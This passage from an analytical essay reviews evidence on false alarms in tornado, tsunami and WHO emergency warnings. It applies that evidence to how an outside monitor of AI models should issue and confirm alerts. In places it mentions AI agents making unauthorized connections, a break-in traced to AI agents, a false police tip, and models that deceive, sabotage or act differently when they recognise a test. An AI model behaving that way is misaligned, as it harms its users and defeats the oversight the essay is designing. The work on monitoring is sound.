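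Trainor and colleagues believed they had found the first direct quantitative link between false alarm ratios and protective behavior, but they urged significant caution. Differences between the events could also explain the link. The 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, so there were only 17 local ratios to compare. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to some very violent storms, and the regression did not control for how violent each one was. The three-year ratio also included the year of the event, so a warning with no tornado raised the local ratio and gave residents less reason to shelter that day. The response rate was 11%, and women, white people and those over 65 were overrepresented.

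*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger survey, found no link between the actual share of local tornado warnings that were false alarms and whether people said they had taken action after a warning. The researchers questioned 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%. About three in ten lived in counties where every tornado warning of the previous five years had been false.

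The two results seem to conflict by more than noise in the data would explain. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, an actual false alarm ratio ten points higher went with odds of action that were 3% to 6% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by their reported p-values, a fall of more than about 6% would be hard to reconcile with their data, but Trainor and colleagues found a fall of 18%. One possible reason is that nearly all the ratios in the Southeast were very high. People whose warnings are wrong 80% of the time may behave much like people whose warnings are wrong 95% of the time, and the surveys provide little evidence about what would happen if the figure fell to 30%.

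Some of the answers contradicted the fable. People who thought false alarms were more common were also more likely to say they had taken action. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Relief and gratitude were much stronger after a false alarm than during a warning, while anger hardly changed. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. As a reason for not acting, people gave "I did not believe the storm was a threat" about three times as often as doubt about the alert's accuracy.

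### What happens in experiments

An experiment can assign people to more or less reliable forecasts, which a survey cannot do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) gives the details. The 354 participants were psychology students who could win prize money. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. Some students received recommendations from a decision aid. At the normal setting, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 at a more cautious setting.

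Students with the more cautious aid, which gave more false alarms, trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and said they knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found it for weather decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast increased compliance more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

The false alarm ratio hardly differed between the two settings, at 64% and 68%, but the number of recommendations differed by about a quarter. The students may have lost faith in the advice or grown tired of getting so much of it, and we can't tell which from this comparison. Compliance also fell when the aid became less cautious, giving fewer false alarms but missing more freezes, according to Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual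 adaptation choices*.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested false alarms and misses separately in an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten simulated seasons, participants received 500 points and a forecast, and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. Every forecast gave a probability, and those of 60% or more came with a warning. For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, another saw forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third saw forecasts that often understated it.

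People who had seen exaggerated forecasts paid less for protection after a warning, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, while people who had seen understated forecasts paid more whether or not there was a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability. Even participants with a bad forecaster paid more when that probability was higher.

The second result is surprising given the experiment's design, because the participants who responded more strongly to warnings were the ones with the higher share of false alarms. Participants with understated forecasts could expect about 82% of their warnings to be false, compared with about 57% for those with exaggerated forecasts, because their few warnings came in seasons when the real risk was low. But they could expect only one or two warnings in nine seasons, and about four extreme seasons without a warning. They were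 probably influenced more by how dangerous the world seemed than by how often the warnings had been right. This is hard to reconcile with models like Roulston and Smith's, in which compliance depends only on the share of alerts that turn out false.

Being able to check an alarm seems to make a much bigger difference. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four laboratory experiments with 256 people, who used an alarm in a quality-control task while also doing other work. Depending on the group, the alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In the first experiment, people had no information besides the alarm. When it was right half the time or less, most of them left many alarms unanswered.

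Earlier experiments had shown that many people match probabilities, responding to about 30% of alarms if about 30% are real. This is a poor strategy. If three alarms in ten are real and a person answers three at random, they will on average catch only about one real danger and waste about two responses. Under the cost-loss rule, they should answer either all ten or none.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though this took time from their other work. The cry-wolf effect shrank greatly, and it stayed small in the third experiment, when checking took more effort. In the fourth, an additional task changed the pattern. The researchers had expected busier people to check less. Being able to check individual alarms helped. People who know that an alarm is usually wrong have a reason to ignore it, but they can use the underlying data to find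 out whether it is right this time.

Field experiments are rarer. In *Check or Reject?* (2024), von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues gave people a fire-warning app for two weeks. Among the 265 app users in their first study, false alarms reduced motivation, trust in the app and the intention to use it. In a second study, the researchers observed how 58 app users responded on site after false alarms. Fire-safety training beforehand increased their motivation, but turning the app into a game had no effect. Two weeks is too short to show whether people would ignore a fire alarm a year later.

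### The sirens in Carnation

Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, would flood if a 200-foot dam upstream failed. The dam supplies water to Seattle, which runs the warning system, but not to Carnation. In July 2020, a crew working on the system accidentally set off loudspeakers that announced the dam had failed and told everyone to evacuate. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. Residents grabbed their pets and got stuck in traffic, and some believed they were about to die.

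By March 2024 the town had had eight false alarms. One resident, Collienne Becker, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded, and nobody else came. Eight alarms in four years are hardly enough to make people stop noticing them, so the residents' inaction looks like disbelief rather than fatigue. Faulty equipment and human error caused the false alarms, and people find those causes hardest to excuse.

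This case doesn't show how much response fell. An empty evacuation site is weak evidence, because many people tried to drive out of town in the other direction during the first alarm. Residents may also have learned to check social media, where the correct answer sometimes appeared before officials gave it. Some people also became better prepared. The director of the town's senior center said her staff now understood the evacuation procedures better.

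### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Deaths and injuries are an indirect measure of whether people obeyed a warning, because they also depend on the tornado's path, how strong the houses are and whether anyone was awake to hear the siren. Asking people what they would do is more direct, but they can easily say they will listen next time and then not do so. Reports of recent behavior are better, though most people are inclined to remember taking shelter even if they didn't. Experiments record real choices, but participants can lose only points or small sums of money.

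People also have far more opportunity to learn from false alarms in an experiment. LeClerc and Joslyn's students saw dozens of recommendations and could compare each with the outcome. The average respondent in the southeastern surveys lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and might well not have heard about a tornado that touched down 20 miles away. Respondents probably had not learned the true false-alarm ratio, so a cry-wolf effect that depends on experience should be weaker outside the laboratory.

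The kind of false alarm may also matter. When a storm passes without a tornado, residents have usually seen black clouds and can understand why forecasters were worried, but the people of Carnation heard a siren on a dry summer morning. In June 2026, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick reviewed the research in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* and concluded, much as Mackie did, that false alarms generally don't reduce appropriate responses if people understand the basis for the warning. That would explain why tornado surveys find weak or inconsistent effects while a broken siren seems to have done real damage. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly by giving people justified and unjustified false alarms in otherwise identical conditions.

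### Rare alerts with expert readers

Alert fatigue depends on the total number of warnings people receive from all sources. A monitor of AI might issue two or three alerts a year, mainly to officials and journalists who would pass them on, and is unlikely to tire anyone out by itself. But its readers will also be getting developers' disclosures, evaluation reports, forecasts and cybersecurity advisories. In the United States, different agencies send phone alerts under different policies, and a person who turns them off after too many missing-child notices could then miss a tornado warning. An AI monitor could help a little by giving its alerts a distinctive format and never using that format for ordinary reports.

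The bigger worry is that people will stop believing the alerts, and the rarity of AI alerts could make this more or less likely. People living with tornado warnings don't know their local false alarm ratio, but a journalist can look up every alert a monitor has issued and mention the mistakes in the next story. If there have been only two alerts and one was false, readers will remember it. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado warnings where they are common may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. A closer comparison for Carnation was the false missile alert sent to Hawaii's residents in January 2018. In a follow-up survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

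Rare dangers are also easy to underestimate. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that people judge an unlikely event less likely when they learn about it from experience than from a description, perhaps especially after repeated false alarms. If the first five alerts about AI behavior come to nothing, readers may conclude that the danger is imaginary. Yet if each alert had a 5% chance of being followed by harm, all five would come to nothing 77% of the time.

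However, expert readers can check an alert more easily than someone who hears a siren can. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that a monitor should publish enough evidence, such as the test setup and the model's actions, for another team to repeat the test. This is easier for a model anyone can download than for one whose developer holds the logs. Checking also takes time, and an official who waits for a second team when harm is imminent is making the mistake Becker described. The analogy is also limited because none of these experiments tested officials or journalists.

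The evidence gives some idea of how large K should be. Suppose that in the earlier example, where acting means losing 5 units to prevent a loss of 100, one false alarm reduces compliance with the next alert from 80% to 75%. If the chance of danger at that next alert is 15%, full compliance is worth 15 − 5 = 10 units, so the five-point drop loses 0.5 units. With K at 0.5 and no penalty for a miss, the threshold rises only from 5% to about 5.6%. K would reach 4 only if compliance fell by the same amount on eight later alerts, which a monitor of this kind could take several years to issue. On these numbers, a single false alarm is not a good reason to be much more cautious about warning.

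The result changes if the next danger could cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, because the same five-point fall in compliance then adds about 75 units. A monitor that expects to warn of a catastrophe one day therefore has good reason to protect its credibility, even if most of its alerts are about smaller matters. However, the five-point fall is an invented figure, and no study has measured how long a fall in compliance lasts for an audience like this one.

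A miss could distort later responses too. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people who had seen understated forecasts paid more for protection and gave less weight to the stated probability after a warning, which made them more likely to overspend on a small risk. Likewise, a bank that suffered losses after a monitor issued no warning might no longer be reassured by the absence of warnings, and might stop using a useful model the next time the monitor reported a slight danger.

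Politics can weaken trust in warnings in ways that a false alarm ratio would not measure. In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, ordered evacuations after a forecast of dangerous waves. The waves were extreme, but flooding and damage were limited, and critics asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Two months earlier, a mayor in the Hawke's Bay region had refused to join neighboring councils in declaring an emergency before a cyclone, and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues use the term "institutional trust fatigue" for the underlying problem, in which people who distrust the authorities treat a precautionary warning as further evidence against them. If an alert named an AI company, that company and its allies would have a strong motive to present the alert as evidence against whoever issued it.

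Eaves and colleagues propose holding a public review after each event and giving the affected communities a say in setting the thresholds beforehand. California already requires open reports after emergencies, but the researchers point out that such reviews tend to focus on what the agency learned rather than on whether the public accepts its decisions. For an AI monitor, the affected communities would include the hospitals and banks that have to act on its alerts. If they had helped choose the threshold, they would be more likely to see a warning that came to nothing as justified.

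## Tsunami warnings: alert first, confirm later

US tsunami forecasters send their first message within minutes of a large earthquake, before they know whether there is a dangerous wave, and correct it as measurements come in. This is a provisional alert, which a monitor issues on preliminary evidence while gathering more to confirm, change or cancel the alert. Hawaii has relied on such alerts for more than seventy years, and many of them were not followed by a dangerous wave.

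### The two stages

Earthquake vibrations travel 10 to 50 times faster than a tsunami, according to the National Research Council's *Tsunami Detection and Forecasting* (2011). Analysts can therefore work out the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude long before the tsunami reaches a distant coast. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu usually sends its first message 5 to 8 minutes after the earthquake, according to Kong and Wang's *PTWC Enhanced Products* (2025).

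Forecasters can't reliably predict a tsunami from earthquake data. A tsunami usually forms when the seafloor moves up or down, so a large earthquake that moves it sideways may produce none. Analysts also can't measure an earthquake's full size while it is still going on, and in 2004 the fault off Sumatra kept breaking for nearly eight minutes. Forecasters therefore follow preset criteria. For example, a template that Kong and Wang offer to countries around the South China Sea calls for a warning if a shallow undersea earthquake reaches magnitude 7.6 and the waves are less than three hours away.

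Later messages use measurements of the water. Sensors on the deep seabed detect the pressure change as a tsunami passes, and a buoy relays the reading by satellite. Tide gauges show how high the water rises at the coast. Forecasters feed both into computer models of the wave. The National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022), the directive for the two US warning centers, forbids them to publish a forecast of coastal wave heights until they check it against at least one sea-level gauge.

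The centers issue four kinds of message:

| Message | Meaning | Forecast wave height | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information statement | An earthquake has occurred, usually with no threat of a destructive tsunami | None set | Usually none |
| Watch | A tsunami may arrive later | None set | Prepare to act |
| Advisory | Currents or waves could endanger people in or near the water | 0.3 to 1 m | Close beaches, clear harbors |
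| Warning | Widespread flooding is possible | Over 1 m, or impact unknown | Evacuate low-lying coasts |

An advisory means the danger is smaller, while a watch means forecasters don't yet know how large it is and still have time to find out. The wave thresholds apply in US states and territories and in Canada, and only once there is a forecast. Other countries receive a "tsunami threat" message from the Honolulu center and choose their own alert levels. The centers cancel an alert when waves are below 0.3 m and diminishing at most of the places they monitor. Until then, each message gives the time of the next one, normally 30 to 60 minutes later.

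### False alarms in Hawaii

The United States set up its tsunami warning system after a tsunami from the Aleutian Islands killed about 160 people in Hawaii in 1946. By 1996, Hawaii had evacuated its coasts after 20 warnings, and no damaging tsunami had followed 15 of them, according to the Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Federal/State Working Group's *Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Implementation Plan* (1996). That false alarm ratio of 75% is about the same as for American tornado warnings. But Hawaii's evacuations came only every two or three years, which is rare enough for people to remember each one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that no destructive tsunami hit US shores after any of the 16 warnings issued between 1982 and 2006.

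The evacuation of May 7, 1986, followed an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the Aleutians. The state government sent everyone home, and a huge traffic jam filled the coast when the tsunami arrived. The waves were less than two feet high, but if they had been large, the evacuation could have put people in their path. The 1996 plan cites a state study that estimated the lost business at $30 million to $40 million.

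Hawaii evacuated again on October 4, 1994, after an earthquake in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The Associated Press' *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System* put the cost at $30 million, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the state estimated it at $50 million. The $30 million figure may actually be for 1986. The warning closed the schools on a sunny day when the surf was rising, and several hundred surfers were in the water when the tsunami arrived.

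Deep-ocean sensors helped prevent an evacuation of Hawaii in November 2003. After an earthquake in the Aleutians, the warning center in Alaska issued a warning for its own region, while Hawaii was under an advisory. A sensor then showed that the tsunami was small, and the Alaska center canceled its warning. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tsunami detectors work as advertised* (2004) reported an estimate that avoiding the evacuation saved Hawaii $60 million to $70 million. The sensors had cost about $10 million to develop and install.

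That estimate probably overstates the sensors' contribution. Charles McCreery, the director of the Honolulu center, told the newspaper that the reading confirmed what the staff already suspected from coastal data. Some years later, Gerard Fryer, a geophysicist at the center, told the Star-Advertiser that sensor data had not changed a decision in any recent event. He added that with modern analysis of the earthquakes, there would have been no warning in 1986 or 1994. If so, much of the reduction in false alarms came from better first-stage evidence.

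The system still makes mistakes. In October 2012, the center initially said that a distant earthquake posed no threat to Hawaii, then reversed that assessment about two hours later. Officials evacuated all of Waikiki and other low-lying areas, but the waves were very small, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Tsunami Barely Noticeable, No Significant Damage Reported* (2012).

When the waves do no damage, McCreery, Weinstein and Kong (2025), in *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis*, advise officials to say "non-destructive tsunami" rather than "false alarm", because a tsunami did arrive. They also advise teaching the press and public about the limits of forecasting. Right after the 1986 evacuation, a scientist at the center likewise insisted that there had been real waves, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The advice makes sense, since about a third of the people in the tornado survey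 by Trainor and colleagues thought "false alarm" meant a warning without good cause. But an agency could also use the new term to avoid counting its errors. For scoring, a warning of dangerous flooding is a false alarm if no such flooding comes, even if a two-foot wave arrived on time.

### The Kamchatka earthquake of July 29, 2025

The earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula was the sixth largest on record. Analysts first estimated its magnitude at 8.0 and later raised the estimate to 8.8. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* gives the sequence for Hawaii.

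| Time since earthquake | Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:25 p.m. | Earthquake |
| About 9 min | 1:34 p.m. | The center issues a watch |
| 1 h 18 min | 2:43 p.m. | The center raises the watch to a warning |
| 5 h 45 min | 7:10 p.m. | First waves arrive |
| 9 h 13 min | 10:38 p.m. | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 19 h 33 min | 8:58 a.m., July 30 | The center cancels the advisory |

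The watch was based on earthquake data alone. Hawaii needs about three hours to evacuate all its coasts, and the waves were nearly six hours away, so there was time to prepare without ordering anyone to leave. A deep-ocean sensor then recorded a wave with an amplitude of 0.9 m, confirming a major tsunami. The center issued the warning almost four and a half hours before the waves were due, and sirens started within half an hour.

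Guam had also received a watch about ten minutes after the earthquake. Once the center had the sensor reading and a forecast, it replaced the watch with an advisory rather than a warning. The highest wave on a gauge there was only 0.23 m. The second stage therefore let the center avoid an evacuation in Guam and confirm, the same afternoon, that Hawaii needed one.

The highest reading in Hawaii was 1.74 m, at Kahului on Maui, so the warning was correct by the 1 m threshold. But the flooding was limited to places such as parking lots and marinas, and there were no reports of casualties or major damage. Judged as a prediction of destructive flooding, the warning was a false alarm. An AI monitor would face the same ambiguity unless it defined in advance which event would make its alert correct.

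The center kept the warning in force for three and a half hours after the first waves arrived. In 1960, a tsunami killed 61 people in Hilo. Its first two waves were small, and residents had gone back to the shore before the large third wave. In 2025, Honolulu told evacuees they could go home soon after the downgrade but should still be careful near the water (Honolulu Department of Emergency Management, *Tsunami Warning downgraded to Advisory*, 2025).

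### Whether the alert was overstated

Honolulu's review of the evacuation, published in July 2026, found that 92% of the vehicle traffic on Oahu had been unnecessary (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic*). The figure came from the initial findings of a state traffic study. Many people drove away from places that were not at risk, and some near the coast could have gone to a higher floor of a tall building instead. The city's maps showed one zone for ordinary tsunamis and a larger one for extreme tsunamis, and many people didn't know which applied.

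Jennifer Walter, deputy director of Honolulu's emergency management department, still considered the evacuation a success because it got people out of danger quickly. Congestion in the main evacuation zone had largely cleared before the first wave was due, and nobody died. But Walter said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (2026) that a tsunami from a nearby earthquake would leave people less than 30 minutes to evacuate. A similar traffic jam could then be deadly.

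The 92% figure is mainly evidence that people didn't know whether the warning applied to them. Most of those drivers would probably have been safe where they were even if the waves had been as high as the forecast allowed, so the figure doesn't show that the center should have withheld the warning. The same problem arose in 1986. McCreery and colleagues list "stay put unless in hazard area" among the lessons of that year's evacuation.

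Steven Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued in the online newspaper Civil Beat that the center's forecasts were accurate but that emergency managers had turned them into blanket alarms. The center expected the strongest effects in harbors facing north and northwest, yet sirens also sounded along southern shores, where Businger reported no discernible tsunami waves. He worried that people might then ignore a more dangerous tsunami. Richard Wiens, an editor at Civil Beat, thought people should be grateful for the alerts, which he saw as messages from experts in an imprecise science. He thought survivors of the 1946 tsunami would have dearly loved to get one.

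Part of Businger's complaint is about the center's rules, because the Weather Service directive tells it to put the whole state under any warning for a distant tsunami. Laura Kong, who directs the International Tsunami Information Center, argued for simple alerts in Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025). Kong feared that if officials named some towns and left out others, people in a panic might hear only part of the message. Forecasters also have little data for deciding which towns to leave out. Only two coastal gauge stations lie between the western Pacific and Hawaii, and when waves reach the one nearer Hawaii, they are an hour or less from Kauai. Businger is probably right that officials could have told people on the southern shores more during the evening, but it is less clear that they could safely have left those people out of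 the original warning.

An overstated alert can also do direct harm. Japan had only about two hours before the Kamchatka waves arrived, and its authorities issued evacuation warnings for more than two million people within minutes of the earthquake. According to *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami* (Dengler, 2025), one woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground. Ten people in Hokkaido were injured while evacuating.

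### When forecasters can afford to wait

A forecaster can wait for confirmation before ordering an evacuation if

time to confirm + time to act < time until the harm

In 2025, tsunami waves took 5 hours 45 minutes to reach Hawaii. An evacuation there takes about 3 hours, so the warning center had about 2 hours 45 minutes to confirm the danger, and it needed only 1 hour 18 minutes. According to the US Geological Survey, tsunamis from the central Aleutians can reach Hawaii in about 4.5 hours. That would still leave about an hour and a half for confirmation.

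There is no time to confirm a tsunami before warning a coast close to the earthquake. On December 5, 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off northern California, where damaging waves could have reached the Humboldt County shore within 10 minutes. *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (Owen, 2025) explains that the Alaska center must issue an alert within five minutes but usually needs 30 to 60 minutes to get the evidence to adjust it. The center warned nearly 5 million people, from southern Oregon to the San Francisco Bay Area, and canceled the warning about an hour later. The fault had moved sideways, and the waves barely exceeded two inches.

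Marcou (2025) argues in *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* that the immediate warning made sense for Humboldt County but not for the Bay Area. Waves would have taken an hour and a half to reach the East Bay, so Marcou thinks residents could have waited ten minutes while scientists checked how the fault had moved. Dave Snider, the Alaska center's warning coordinator, told Owen that the check can take as long as twenty minutes. Finding that the fault moved sideways doesn't rule out a tsunami either, since that kind of movement led to the 2018 tsunami disaster at Palu, Indonesia. Still, the East Bay would have had more than an hour left after a twenty-minute wait. A watch like Hawaii's would have suited the evidence better than a warning, provided that the remaining hour was long enough to evacuate.

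### What could play the sensor's part for an AI model

The first stage would be easy to copy. For example, a monitor that sees an AI agent make an unauthorized connection to an outside server could publish a provisional alert that describes the behavior, asks the model's users to prepare, and gives the time of the next update. It would be harder to find evidence soon afterwards that would confirm the alert or justify withdrawing it. The times in this table are rough guesses.

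| Evidence | What it could settle | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Another team repeats the test | Whether the test setup was at fault | Hours or days if anyone can download the model, longer if the developer must grant access |
| The developer's logs | What the model did and what instructions it had | Hours if the developer looks at once, months if nobody looks |
| Logs from the outside server | Whether the model got in and what it did there | Hours or days once the owner knows to look |

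OpenAI took days to trace a break-in to its own agents, and Anthropic took roughly two months to detect the false police tip, so the slow part of confirming an alert is probably getting someone to look. Deep-ocean sensors send their readings to the tsunami warning centers without anyone having to ask the owner's permission. An AI monitor would need an agreement with developers before any incident, perhaps giving it the relevant logs within a day of a provisional alert.

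Nobody can predict when harm from an AI model will arrive, so a monitor can't apply the waiting rule as precisely as a tsunami forecaster can. It can still estimate the expected loss from a delay, which was about 0.5 units for the week's wait in the earlier example. A watch could be worthwhile during that week even though a full alert was not. For example, users might lose 0.1 units by preparing but prevent half of the expected loss, or about 0.25 units. A bank could prepare by lining up a replacement model, limiting the agent's access to outside networks and preserving its logs.

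Compensation could make people more willing to act before confirmation. Dengler describes an insurance scheme that pays Pacific island countries as soon as the Honolulu center issues a threat message for their shores, as long as they respond appropriately. They get the money even if the waves turn out to be small. A similar fund could reimburse a hospital for suspending a model during a provisional alert. Somebody would have to pay for the fund, and the hospital would need to show that it had switched the model off.

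Provisional alerts are best suited to events such as a suspected break-in, where logs may show within hours what happened. They are much less suitable when a monitor suspects that a model tends to deceive its users or sabotage their work. A deep-ocean sensor measures the same wave that will reach the coast, and measuring the wave doesn't change it. A repeat test measures only what the model does in another test, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. A clean result would therefore be weak grounds for canceling the alert, and decisive evidence might take months or never come. In such a case, the monitor should require stronger evidence before it issues any alert, because it can't honestly promise to confirm or cancel one soon.

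## WHO emergency declarations: expert judgment against written criteria

A tsunami center can usually settle its doubts within hours, but the World Health Organization (WHO) often has to decide whether to declare a global emergency before anyone knows how many people have the disease, and better figures can take weeks. Its rules are quite precise about what countries must report to WHO but much looser about when WHO should declare an emergency. Critics have accused WHO of declaring emergencies both too readily and too late under the same written definition.

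### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain the rules for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets out the latest version.

The process normally starts with the country where the outbreak is. It must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. A second group of diseases, which includes cholera and Ebola, works differently. As *IHR brief 2* explains, countries must always assess these but need to notify WHO only if the answers to a set of questions call for it. The questions are in Annex 2 of the regulations, and they also apply to anything else of potential international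 concern, such as a cluster of severe respiratory illness with no known cause:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. This threshold is low because, under the annex's guidance, an event counts as unusual if its cause is unknown, and the answer to the fourth question is yes if foreign journalists have asked for information.

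WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as the press. It asks the country concerned to verify them, which has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses WHO's help in assessing the event, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. Otherwise, WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with other governments until there is an emergency, confirmed international spread or a similarly urgent reason.

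WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after consulting the affected country. If they can't agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its view on whether there is an emergency. In practice, Directors-General consulted a committee before every declaration until 2026. The affected country can present its case to the committee but can't ask for a postponement. The committee only advises, and the Director-General must send its views to all governments along with the decision.

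A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers at airports. They are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. They are also supposed to end by the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its polio recommendations in late 2025.

### What the definition requires

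Under the International Health Regulations, an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is "extraordinary", if it puts people in other countries at risk because the disease could cross borders, and if it would "potentially require" countries to coordinate their response. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold. The regulations don't define "extraordinary", the risk condition covers spread that has not happened yet, and the word "potentially" makes the last condition easy to meet.

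The Ebola emergency of 2026 shows how WHO now applies these words. On May 17, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addresses each element in turn. The Congolese province of Ituri had only eight confirmed cases, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the count. No vaccine or treatment had been approved for this species of the virus. WHO considered these facts extraordinary. Two infected travelers in Uganda's capital showed that the disease had crossed a border, and WHO argued that finding the outbreak's true extent would take international cooperation.

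The definition is so open that it can be read to cover even a budget decision, which few of the diplomats who negotiated the regulations are likely to have had in mind. According to the University of Ottawa's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy*, Matthew Herder and colleagues argued in a medical journal in 2025 that the US decision to halt most foreign aid was itself a PHEIC. Their argument was plausible because the cuts could lead to outbreaks in several countries.

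### Contested decisions

| Emergency | Committee first met | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 25, 2009 | April 25, 2009 | August 10, 2010 |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 6, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | March 29, 2016 |
| COVID-19 | January 22, 2020 | January 30, 2020 | May 5, 2023 |
| Mpox | June 23, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | May 11, 2023 |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 14, 2024 | August 14, 2024 | September 5, 2025 |
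| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | May 19, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | Still in force |

The last two rows appear to contain the only declaration and the only termination of 2025 and 2026.

H1N1, or swine flu, was the first test of the procedure. The committee supported a declaration at its first meeting, although it said it needed more information about the virus. In June 2009 WHO also declared a pandemic, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine for a disease that turned out milder than many had feared. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. An official review chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it criticized WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret and for lacking a consistent way to measure severity.

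The H1N1 declaration is hard to call a false alarm. The virus spread around the world, as the definition requires, and researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The definition sets no minimum death rate, but much of the public understood the alarm as a prediction of mass death.

Critics said WHO declared the 2014 Ebola emergency too late. WHO reported the outbreak in Guinea in March and declared an emergency in August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The final toll was more than 11,000. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* attributes the delay partly to the criteria. West African health services needed outside help long before the case count looked exceptional,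 and the article argues that this need should become a primary condition for a declaration.

Written criteria can't make officials willing to use them. Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues list reasons WHO hesitates in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, including fear of being accused of overreacting and pressure from countries that don't want a declaration on their territory. The criticism over H1N1 may well have made officials more cautious in 2014. If so, an apparent false alarm contributed to a later miss without any loss of public trust. A monitor that has just been heavily criticized may set K, the credibility lost through a false alarm, much too high.

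The COVID-19 committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree. Some members thought it was too early, and the committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. A week later it supported a declaration, citing the growing number of cases in other countries. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The panel also found that most countries did too little in February, after the declaration. Jee (2020), a committee member, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of declaring was to get countries with weak health systems to prepare. An earlier declaration would do little for governments that didn't act on it, so the week's delay probably mattered less than the inaction in February.

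In June 2022 the mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency. In July it was still divided, with nine members against and six in favor. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. Cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 between the meetings, but there had been only five deaths. The members had the same figures and the same three criteria, but they disagreed about whether a disease that spread rapidly and rarely killed anyone was extraordinary enough, and they could not resolve that from the definition.

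Tedros went further in May 2026 and declared the Ebola emergency before convening a committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he cited the need for urgent action and said he had consulted the health ministers of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The committee met two days later and agreed. By November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the next day Tedros kept the emergency in force. The early alarm was clearly right, though it did not stop the epidemic. Uganda did better and had found no new cases since July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in August.

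### How consistently committees applied the criteria

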